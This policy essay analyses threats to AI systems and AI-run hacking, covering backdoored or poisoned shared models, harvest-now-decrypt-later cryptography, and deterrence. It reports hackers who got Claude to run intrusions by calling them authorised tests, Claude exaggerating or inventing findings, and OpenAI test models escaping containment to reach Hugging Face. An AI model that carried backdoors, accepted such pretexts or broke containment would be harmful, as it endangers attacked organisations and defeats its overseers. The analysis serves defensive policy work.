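Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different system, and each system has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year. About ten hospitals will be affected each year, and the others can help. If all of them share one system with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten a year, but in most years none are affected, and about once in a century all 1,000 are affected at once. A shared system may be better protected, and its developer can repair it for everyone at once, but there is less to fall back on if it fails.

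In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That failure was accidental and obvious within minutes, but a backdoor in an AI model could spread just as widely without anyone noticing. Banerjee and Aarne describe military drones that work normally until they detect a certain marking on the battlefield, then fail to attack. If a whole fleet used the same model, every drone would have the same weakness.

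In one scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent used across the American economy. The agent adds subtle security flaws to American software, and nobody discovers them for nine months. By then, engineers can no longer tell which code is safe.

A smaller version of that scenario shows the attacker's difficulty. Suppose 60 electricity companies use the same agent to maintain their control software, and each accepts 500 of its changes a year. A hostile state has given the agent a backdoor that adds a security flaw to 1% of the changes it makes for electricity companies. Reviewers catch 80% of the flaws. They take most of those for ordinary mistakes, but one in a hundred leads them to realise that the agent is compromised.

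After a year, about 38 of the 60 companies would have at least one undetected flaw, which the state could use to cut off power during a crisis. But there would be a 91% chance that someone had discovered the backdoor. If the agent added flaws to only 0.1% of changes, the chance of discovery would fall to 21%, but only about six companies would be vulnerable. The state would also need to reach the control systems and find the flaws, which might not be where it needed them.

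### Is it worth the trouble?

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, as summarised by Aanonsen, sees a similar trade-off in cyber operations generally. He thinks speed, intensity and control work against each other, so most operations are too slow, too weak or too unreliable to be very useful. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, agrees that these trade-offs exist but argues that one operation can hit many systems at once, and that states have held back because they weren't willing to risk more. Shared AI models strengthen Healey's point about reach, though they don't give an attacker much more control.

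Stuxnet took years to plan, and its makers reportedly tested it in Israel on centrifuges almost identical to Iran's. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded from the case that cyber sabotage is harder, and defence against it more feasible, than people generally think. To rehearse an attack on a frontier training run, a state would need a similar system of its own, and few states have one.

Poisoning the web is cheaper but hard to limit to a rival's models. American and Chinese developers both train on public web pages, so a Chinese agency that planted a backdoor there might later find it in Chinese models. Anyone who discovered the trigger could also use it. Stuxnet similarly spread well beyond its target and gave other countries code to study.

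Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would invest much yet in making a rival's models worse, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China and think weapons do not yet depend on AI. They expect the incentive to grow as AI becomes more important to weapons. Their view that the race is not urgent is debatable, given how officials in Washington describe the competition.

The claim that victims will probably discover sabotage is hard to test, because the public knows only about the operations that somebody found. Fast16 sat in a public database of suspicious files for nearly ten years before researchers explained what it did. Discovering sabotage also doesn't undo the damage, since a developer that found a backdoor might have to retrain the model on data it trusted. Three months of retraining would use up more than a third of the eight-month lead that CAISI estimates American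 developers have.

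## What does quantum technology add to the incentive to attack?

The prospect of a code-breaking quantum computer gives states a reason to steal encrypted data they cannot yet read. This reason is stronger for diplomatic and military secrets than for AI models, which go out of date quickly. In 2026, AI models also found weaknesses in some of the encryption now in use, so an AI developer may hold code-breaking knowledge that a rival state would want.

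### Harvest now, decrypt later

When two computers connect, they usually use public-key encryption to agree on a secret key, then use that key to encrypt everything else with a faster cipher. Quantum computers should not be able to break the faster cipher if its keys are long enough. But a spy who recorded the whole connection could later use a quantum computer that can break public-key encryption to work out the secret key from the opening exchange, then read the rest. Security specialists call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later".

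Harvesting encrypted data can be worthwhile even if the attacker is unlikely ever to decrypt it. Suppose an agency has already tapped a cable and spends $1 million storing an embassy's encrypted traffic. If the contents would be worth $100 million, the agency breaks even with a 1% chance of ever reading them. The threat of punishment does little to deter it, because the victim will probably never notice.

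The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for deciding which data are at risk. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the years needed to replace the encryption, and *Z* the years until someone can break it. The data are at risk if

*X* + *Y* > *Z*

Suppose data must stay secret for 15 years (*X*), replacing the encryption takes 5 years (*Y*), and a quantum computer that can break the current encryption is 10 years away (*Z*). The data are at risk because *X* + *Y* is 20, which is more than *Z*. A message sent today must stay secret until year 15, but a spy who kept a copy could read it from year 10. A message sent in year 5, just before the new encryption is in place, must stay secret until year 20, so the spy would have ten years to exploit it. Replacing the encryption overnight would protect later messages but not today's, which must stay secret for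 more than 10 years.

The rule gives a different answer for most AI secrets. If a model's weights need protecting for two years and the developer can replace its encryption in one, harvesting threatens the weights only if *Z* is under three years. Training methods probably lose their value about as fast. Information about people stays useful for longer, and a personnel file could help a foreign intelligence service recruit an engineer ten years from now.

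An attacker would gain little from forging the signature on an old software update, so digital signatures are at risk only if *Y* is greater than *Z*. But once a code-breaking machine worked, its owner could forge a supplier's signature and install software on an AI developer's servers, which would help with both theft and sabotage.

### Are states really doing this?

American agencies' warnings about the harvesting of encrypted data have become more definite. In August 2023 they warned that hackers "could target" sensitive information now and decrypt it later, according to Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian encryption standards, thinks adversaries "may benefit" from storing encrypted data, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).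 On December 2, 2026, the NSA said that adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available", according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*.

No government appears to have published a case that outsiders could check, so this remains an official allegation. It would be hard to prove, because an investigator who finds that hackers copied encrypted files can't tell whether they planned to wait for a quantum computer or to steal the key.

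History makes the allegation plausible. In 1943 American code-breakers began work on a store of Soviet telegrams they could not read. They made their first breakthroughs in 1946, and by 1949 the telegrams had helped identify Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had given the Soviet Union secrets of the atomic bomb. NSA rules that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 allowed the agency to keep encrypted messages for as long as they were useful for code-breaking. Other capable agencies probably do the same.

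### How large a machine would it take?

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA encryption have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå, a Swedish cryptographer, calculated that 20 million qubits could break a 2,048-bit RSA key (about 600 digits) in eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He made the same assumptions about the hardware but found a way to do the arithmetic with fewer qubits and to store idle qubits more densely.

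Much of the reduction in qubits comes from accepting a slower machine. Twenty million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. An intelligence agency might accept the slower machine for a few very valuable keys, but a machine that needed a week for each key could break only about 50 a year.

In early 2026, researchers at the start-up Iceberg Quantum lowered the estimate of the number of qubits needed to break RSA encryption to below 100,000. Their design needs links between distant qubits, and these links are hard to build. Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. They kept the details of their attack secret but published a mathematical proof that they had it.

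Existing quantum computers are far smaller. Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits. In September 2025 physicists at Caltech reported holding 6,100 atoms in an array that could one day serve as a computer, but they did not run calculations on it.

A code-breaking machine would need fewer qubits if the qubits were better. On Willow, a group of about 100 qubits stores one unit of information and makes an error about once in 700 rounds of correction. Each step up in the size of the group cuts the error rate by a factor of about 2.1. At that rate, a machine that could tolerate only one error in a trillion rounds would need roughly 8,000 qubits for each unit. If better qubits raised the factor to 10, it would need fewer than 1,500.

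### How fast are governments replacing the encryption?

Governments and companies can't control when a rival builds such a machine, but they can replace their encryption sooner. Reports disagree about the main American deadline for doing so. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) says an executive order in June 2026 moved it from 2035 to 2030. But Matishak and Martin reported that agencies have until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. A White House memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), requires agencies to remove "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030. That wording fits Matishak and Martin's account better, since it allows some systems to take longer.

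| Who | Date | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| US national security agencies | January 1, 2027 | New purchases must use post-quantum cryptography |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Their own systems switch |
| Google | 2029 | Its own systems switch |
| US federal agencies | 2030 | The most important systems switch to new ways of agreeing on keys |
| US federal agencies | 2031 | The same systems switch to new signatures |

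China is choosing its own post-quantum algorithms. It invited proposals from October 2025 to June 2026, according to *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region*, a survey by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA. If Chinese agencies finish switching to post-quantum encryption later than American ones, the United States will have longer to collect their encrypted traffic for later decryption.

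### The lattice results of November 2026

The switch depends on the new encryption being sound. Two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. The equations 3*x* + 5*y* = 21 and 2*x* + *y* = 7 are easy to solve, giving *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. If each total might be slightly wrong, several answers could fit. With hundreds of unknowns, no publicly known method finds the right answer in a practical amount of time, even on a quantum computer.

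Cryptographers can also describe the problem as finding the nearest point in a lattice, a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. The American standards keep keys short by using equations with a repeating pattern, which correspond to "structured" lattices. But the pattern gives an attacker something extra to exploit.

On November 30, Anthropic published results that its AI had found about lattices, including a new quantum attack on some structured lattices. A group of outside cryptographers had received the results two weeks earlier. Their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking the American standards.

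The attack matters mainly because its running time grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks as the lattice's repeating pattern gets larger. If *n* is the size of that pattern, the running time of earlier attacks grows roughly like 2^*n*, while that of the new one grows like *n*^(log *n*). Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 makes earlier attacks take 2^256 times longer, but the new one only about 130,000 times longer.

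In practice the constants are so large that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards this way. The larger versions also keep *n* at 256 and add more components, so the slower growth doesn't directly help an attacker.

The group expects the attack to improve, though it may never threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the switch, because a quantum computer could break today's encryption with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace any one of them. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards. According to Otto, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

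### The weaknesses nobody has described

Separately, on December 2 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

That day the NSA also advised the owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to list the public-key algorithms they use and identify equipment they can't update. Matishak and Martin reported that the guidance allows 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

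At first it was unclear whether the warning referred to the lattice results. On December 3 Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new, valid and "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse would not say which algorithms the discovery affected or whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

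In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and are not an immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates secret.

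Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from the NSA's list of algorithms to look for that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect a large share of internet traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because earlier NSA guidance had already excluded the same curves. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reported that an unnamed source had told him one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". This is unconfirmed, and Schneier stressed that cryptographers call a system broken even if it is only weaker than they expected.

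The difference between those meanings can be huge. Breaking P-256 on ordinary computers should take about 2^128 steps. If a new method needed 2^100, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. If the method needed 2^80, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weakness is without knowing the number of steps.

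If an attack on the encryption works on ordinary computers, *Z* in Mosca's rule no longer depends on quantum hardware. A state that has harvested the right traffic might be able to read it as soon as it learns the method and can afford the computing.

### A new reason to break into an AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, but neither could reliably keep out a capable state. Foreign intelligence agencies badly want the secret method the companies now hold. It might fit in a few pages, which would make it harder to guard than a model's weights. A thief could also take the model that found the method, which might find other methods.

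This kind of theft suits a state that already has a large archive of encrypted traffic, because the stolen method could let it decrypt old recordings. China also has a defensive motive, because its national standard for public-key encryption, SM2, uses a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda's inference is right and the weakness applies to such curves generally, Chinese officials will want the details to find out how exposed their own systems are.

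The NSA's involvement is likely to increase their suspicion, since the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, cites two people who said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The two people said the agency was also considering security clearances for such work and a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

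Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. Nobody without access to classified information can answer that, and a Chinese official would have to consider that the agency might have used the weaknesses for years.

The secret may not last long, because two companies found weaknesses independently and others could do the same. Schneier expects a pause in research to help for only a few months, until openly available models catch up. Stealing the secret would then give the attacker only a short head start, although a few months might be enough to read a valuable archive.

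### An advantage that depends on secrecy

Part of an AI lead is visible, because companies sell their models and publish test scores, and an AI-equipped army may want its enemies to know what it can do. By contrast, a secret ability to break codes loses much of its value once the victim finds out, because the victim can change its encryption. Britain, for example, kept its wartime success against Germany's Enigma cipher secret until the 1970s.

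Secrecy also gives the owner a reason to hold back. Suppose a state can read a rival's messages. If it acts on them cautiously, it gains $1 billion a year and has a 20% chance each year of being noticed, so the access lasts five years on average and is worth $5 billion. If it acts on everything it reads, it might gain $2 billion a year but face a 50% chance of discovery each year. The access would then last two years on average and be worth only $4 billion.

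Rivals therefore have little idea how far ahead the other side is in code-breaking. A government can at least test the other country's public AI models. If it fears a secret code-breaking machine, it has to spy on the laboratories and agencies that might be building one, and finding nothing would not reassure it much.

The advantage also shrinks once a rival replaces its encryption, because a code-breaking machine can then read only what its owner has already collected. A state that expects to have such a machine in ten years has reason to harvest as much encrypted data as possible before the rival switches. A faster switch may therefore cause more harvesting in the short term, although it leaves less to collect later.

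### Quantum communication and sensing

Quantum key distribution, which sends encryption keys by quantum communication, would protect harvested traffic even if someone later built a code-breaking quantum computer. Its main limit is distance, because only about 1% of the light particles survive 100 kilometres of good optical fibre. One in ten billion survives 500 kilometres, so a source that sent a billion a second would get one through every ten seconds.

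China's quantum key distribution link between Beijing and Shanghai covers the distance with relay stations, which receive a key and send it on. Each station briefly holds the key in readable form, so a spy could attack the stations instead of the fibre. The equipment also can't confirm who is at the other end, so the link needs a separate method of authentication. The NSA recommends post-quantum cryptography instead for national security systems. Neither technology would protect an AI model from someone who had stolen an administrator's password.

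Quantum sensors create more familiar reasons to spy. A rival would want their designs and test results, as it would for a new radar. Sensors that allow navigation without satellites would be valuable in a war where both sides jammed satellite signals. Better magnetic sensors might help find submarines, but a submarine's magnetic field weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling the detection range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive.

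### Is the threat overstated?

Sceptics point out that code-breaking quantum computers don't exist and that most secrets lose their value long before anyone could build one. Spies also have easier methods, such as hacking an official's computer and reading email there, which doesn't require breaking any encryption. Modern web connections use a new key each time, so a quantum computer that took a week to break each key could decrypt only a tiny part of a large archive of intercepted traffic.

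Much of the traffic worth harvesting is also becoming protected against future quantum computers. The internet company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption to agree on keys.

The undisclosed weaknesses have not changed every expert's mind. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised companies to switch quickly. According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce called the switch a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Soghoian also warns that rushing it could take down important systems.

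These are good reasons not to panic, but they don't justify waiting. A spy with one slow machine would choose the most valuable keys, and governments know which of their own secrets must last for decades. Old equipment can take many years to replace, and nobody can take back traffic that a rival has already recorded. The estimated size of the machine required fell by a factor of at least 20 in six years. The events of 2026 also weaken the assumption that *Z* will shrink gradually, in step with visible progress in quantum hardware, because an AI model might find a mathematical shortcut without warning.

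For AI developers, signatures and these unexpected shortcuts are stronger reasons for urgency than harvesting. A rival that wants this year's best model would gain little from recording encrypted data that it can't read until 2035, and much more from being able to impersonate a trusted supplier now.

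## Does AI-run hacking favour the attacker?

AI currently favours attackers against organisations that are slow to repair known flaws, but less clearly against well-defended ones. State-linked hackers have gone from using AI as an assistant to letting it carry out most of an intrusion. Defenders can use the same models, sometimes before attackers get them, to find flaws, but they still have to repair those flaws in time.

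### From helper to operator

Until 2025, hackers mostly used language models to write convincing fraudulent emails, translate text, research targets and program faster. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described the benefits hackers gained in late 2025 as productivity gains.

The first public report of AI carrying out most of a cyber attack came in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into "a handful". They got Claude to help by presenting the attacks as authorised security tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

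In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At ten minutes for every four hours of work, one person could in principle supervise 24 intrusions at once. The real number was probably lower because the hackers had to check Claude's findings, which it often exaggerated and sometimes invented.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It did not publish its evidence for this or name the victims, so outsiders can't check the attribution. The 80 to 90% figure is also the company's own estimate, based partly on how many requests arrived and how fast.

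In July 2026, up to eight AI agents working together spent four days attacking an Asian government, according to the Israeli security company Dream. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) says the agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) says the operation then moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), says only that the agents scanned the nuclear agency for weaknesses.

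Dream did not name the targeted government or blame a specific group, but the Financial Times identified the target as Taiwan. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* reports that messages linked to the hacking tool were in the mainland's simplified Chinese script, while the stolen data were in Taiwan's traditional script. That suggests a Chinese-speaking operator, but not necessarily one who works for a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had combined AI agents with manual work to attack Taiwanese agencies in July. It did not mention China or confirm Dream's figures, and nobody has publicly identified the AI model used.

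Artex, the tool in the most recent case, lets AI agents automate most stages of an intrusion, using a model that the user connects. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that a Chinese engineer published it in July 2026 for research and authorised testing, and withdrew it on October 8 after others had used it in attacks. The withdrawal did little to stop its spread. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 Artex control pages visible on the internet, 90% of which first appeared after the withdrawal, though some belong to researchers.

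On December 4, the New York Times reported that US officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken into a system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. The system was unclassified and held analysis of public information, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that officials and outside experts thought such hackers had probably also used the AI tool Artex against an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department. It was not clear how significant the breaches were.

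This attribution comes from anonymous officials. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) says that the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters and that Beijing routinely denies such allegations. Artex's presence is weak evidence of who was responsible, because many groups use it. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six, and Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, reports that Artex's users include Chinese and North Korean state hackers as well as criminals.

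### What attackers gain

AI makes each hacking attempt cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites British government tests of attacks on a simulated company network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. In July 2026, British and American evaluators used a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through, and the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times in ten.

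In the earlier example, a state has a 10% chance of stealing a $10 billion model. If AI cut the cost of the operation from $50 million to $5 million, a single attempt would be only slightly more attractive, because most of the expected cost comes from possible punishment. But the state could make ten attempts for the original $50 million. If the attempts were independent, its chance of at least one success would rise to 65%, and the chance that the victim caught and punished it at least once would rise to 97%. The attacks would still be worth making if the victim retaliated only once.

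Speed matters most in a crisis. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) points out that a sophisticated attack can take months of preparation and thousands of hours of work. That helps explain why Russian cyber attacks played only a modest part in the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. If AI shortened preparation to days, states could time disruptive cyber attacks to support military ones. They might then have less need to break into a rival's networks years in advance, which would ease the cybersecurity dilemma, but a surprise attack would become more tempting.

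Withers also expects that a sufficiently capable agent could work inside an isolated network without instructions from outside. Stuxnet's makers needed years of intelligence about one plant to make it do that. Such an agent could help sabotage an AI developer's most secure systems, although stealing a model would still require a way to get its weights out of the network.

### When defenders gain more

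Withers thought in 2025 that AI had helped defenders on balance, but that this could change. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (CSET, 2025), Lohn found no single answer because attackers and defenders have too many different goals. The table combines the main conditions from both sources.

| What matters | Defenders gain if | Attackers gain if |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Engineers fix flaws as fast as AI finds them | Unrepaired flaws pile up |
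| Running costs | The best models are cheap enough to use on every system | Defenders can afford them only for some systems |
| Reliability | AI makes repairs that don't break anything | AI keeps making mistakes, which hurt attackers less |
| Human involvement | Attacks still need people for the hardest steps | AI runs whole attacks faster than people can respond |

Running costs matter because a defender has to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a thorough AI check cost $1,000 per system, a company with 10,000 systems would have to pay $10 million to check them all, but an attacker could check any 100 of them for $100,000. Falling prices help the company. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Withers, though the newest models remain expensive. It also helps that when a software supplier repairs a flaw, all its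 customers can benefit.

Mistakes also hurt defenders more than attackers. A bad repair can shut down the system it was meant to protect, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did in 2024, whereas an attacker whose AI fails can usually try elsewhere. But defenders design the systems that attackers have to get through. Lohn suggests that defenders slow down suspicious connections and require a person's approval for dangerous actions, such as deleting important files. An AI agent that works a thousand times faster than a person gains little from that speed if it has to wait for a person's approval.

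### Giving defenders the best models first

Developers can also give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and engineers can repair 200 a month. If attackers got an equally good model after three months, 400 flaws would remain, but engineers would have repaired them all within eight months, which is CAISI's estimate of the American lead over China.

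Early access helps defenders only if they install repairs promptly, so more of it would not help an organisation that is already months behind. Artex typically exploits known flaws that its victims have not repaired, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that AI may already be finding flaws faster than organisations can fix them.

Access to these models can also leak to unauthorised users, as it did with Mythos Preview, or end suddenly. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. The company could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone until July 1. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even American allies can't rely on such models for their defence. China has even less reason to feel safer, because an American agency with early access could use some of the flaws the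 models find in its own attacks instead of reporting them.

### Why open-weight models weaken attribution

Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because the hackers were using its service. It could study their requests, ban their accounts and warn the victims. When hackers download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, no provider can see their requests or cut them off. Lee adds that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal use even where they could see it.

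Open-weight models are also good enough to be useful to attackers. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models, according to a Bloomberg report that Lee cites. Other things could have contributed to the increase. In the British and American tests, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 got through the simulated network once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts.

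An AI agent can also obscure the programming style, language and working hours by which investigators sometimes recognise a group. Lohn nevertheless expects attribution to keep depending mostly on intercepted communications, motive, and who owns the computers behind an attack. The American case against hackers working for Nanjing Xinjiuwei fits this view, because it led to the seizure of their internet domains in August 2026, although the group had been operating since 2018.

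AI agents can also leave evidence behind. Claude kept detailed notes throughout the 2025 campaign, and Dream said it had recovered the agents' entire workspace after the July attack. A careless operator using AI agents may therefore leave investigators a fuller record than a human team would.

In the example of the $10 billion model, halving the chance of punishment from 30% to 15% would reduce the success rate an attack needs to break even from 3.5% to 2%. Open-weight models probably reduce the chance of punishment by less than that for now, because the provider's records are only one source of evidence. But these models make it harder for a government to show the public why it blames a rival, which matters if it wants to retaliate.

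### How stolen AI could help steal more

Better AI makes it easier to attack the companies that develop it. Hacktron's researchers, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's systems. A state that stole a frontier model could use it for further thefts without a provider monitoring or blocking that use.

The test results give a rough idea of how much a thief might gain. Five independent attempts would have a 41% chance of at least one success at Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, and a 99% chance at a leading American model's rate of at least six in ten. The evaluators had switched off the American models' safeguards, which a thief could also try to do. But the simulated network was weakly defended, so the gain against a frontier developer would be much smaller.

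The thief would also need suitable computers. Matt Tait, a former specialist at Britain's signals intelligence agency, argues that the best models can't escape and run in the wild because they need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". This requirement is much less of an obstacle for a government with its own data centres.

The loop is weakest when the developer has already used the model to repair its own systems, because most of the flaws the thief would look for have been fixed. A stolen model is most dangerous if it is new and unreleased. Developers therefore have good reason to use each new model to find and fix flaws in their own systems before doing much else with it.

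### Are ordinary defences enough?

Many security professionals think that familiar measures can keep AI-run attacks under control. CISA said on November 30 that tools like Artex increase the speed and number of attacks but don't change the techniques or the flaws they exploit, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026). It recommended connecting fewer systems to the internet, fixing the riskiest flaws first, using stronger logins and watching for sudden bursts of activity. Artex does not hide its activity by default, Greig reports. Joe Lin, who runs an American offensive hacking company, said that Artex users trade stealth and depth for speed.

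Some fear that defenders won't keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", as Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. He objected that Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break into so many systems, survive on them or escape the police.

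The more modest concern that AI gives defenders less time to respond is harder to dismiss. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an FBI alert which says that some intrusions with Artex have gone from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. An organisation that reviews its security warnings each morning could lose its data overnight. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon executives, attackers can also blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces.

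AI is also not limited to known flaws. In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing with reduced safeguards found a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski fairly blame OpenAI's poor containment, but the incident still showed that the models were capable of such an attack.

The evidence suggests that ordinary defences can protect most organisations, because the known state-linked campaigns mainly exploited familiar weaknesses. But organisations may not use those defences. Even the FBI, which has long urged others to get the basics right, reportedly had its own database breached in these campaigns. AI developers have a harder problem, since a state that badly wants a model can combine AI with unknown software flaws, bribe employees and take its time.

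Better data on how attackers got in would help to settle the disagreement. If nearly all AI-run intrusions over the next year exploit flaws that already had a patch, ordinary defences are adequate and the problem is getting people to use them. If a growing share succeed against fully updated, closely monitored systems, the alarmed view is right about more than the speed of attacks. Researchers could also repeat the simulated attacks on networks that people and AI are actively defending, and compare how long the attackers need with how long the defenders take to notice them.

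Victims hold most of this information and rarely publish it. The FBI's December 5 notice named no victims and did not include the number of incidents. Any count would also overrepresent noisy tools like Artex, which are the easiest to detect.

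## Can the threat of punishment deter attacks on AI systems?

Threats of punishment could probably discourage companies from copying AI models, and may help discourage states from openly sabotaging them. They work much less well against an intelligence service that steals in secret. American penalties have so far been slow, and have hurt attackers little compared with what a frontier model is worth.

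### What a threat needs in order to work

To deter China from stealing a frontier model's weights, the United States must be able to identify the thief soon enough for a response to matter. China's leaders must know roughly which acts would bring a penalty. They must also believe that Washington would impose it even if doing so also hurt the United States, and that Washington would not impose it if China refrained from those acts.

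The promise to hold back matters because, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained, a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he thinks he will be safe standing still. In the inequality used earlier, an attack is worth making if *p* × *V* > *k* + *a* × *R*, where *a* is the chance of punishment and *R* is the harm it would do. If the state expects the same penalty with probability *b* even if it doesn't attack, the last term shrinks to (*a* − *b*) × *R*. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of a $1 billion penalty was worth $300 million as a deterrent. If the state sees a 20% chance of that penalty anyway, the deterrent is worth only $100 million.

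American chip controls are a weak deterrent to distillation because they apply to Chinese companies whether or not they distil American models. The punishment could be severe. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing entirely. But Moonshot has little reason to think that stopping distillation would get it more chips.

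The chance of punishment, *a*, also depends on whether investigators identify the attacker and whether the government then acts on what they find. If the first has a 60% chance and the second a 50% chance, *a* is 30%. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the US government generally identifies who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to publish convincing proof, which lets the attacker deny responsibility. The chance that the government acts may therefore be the lower of the two.

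Choosing a threshold for punishment is also difficult. A rival can learn from a precise one how much it can get away with, while a vague one can look like a bluff. Stealing a frontier model's weights or disabling a large training run would be a fairly clear threshold, but distillation would not, because companies do it gradually through a service open to customers.

### Why states put up with spying

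In 2015 American officials discovered that hackers had copied the personnel records of about 22 million people, many of whom had applied for security clearances. The officials suspected China. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did", and that the United States would have done the same if it could. The US government never publicly punished China for the theft.

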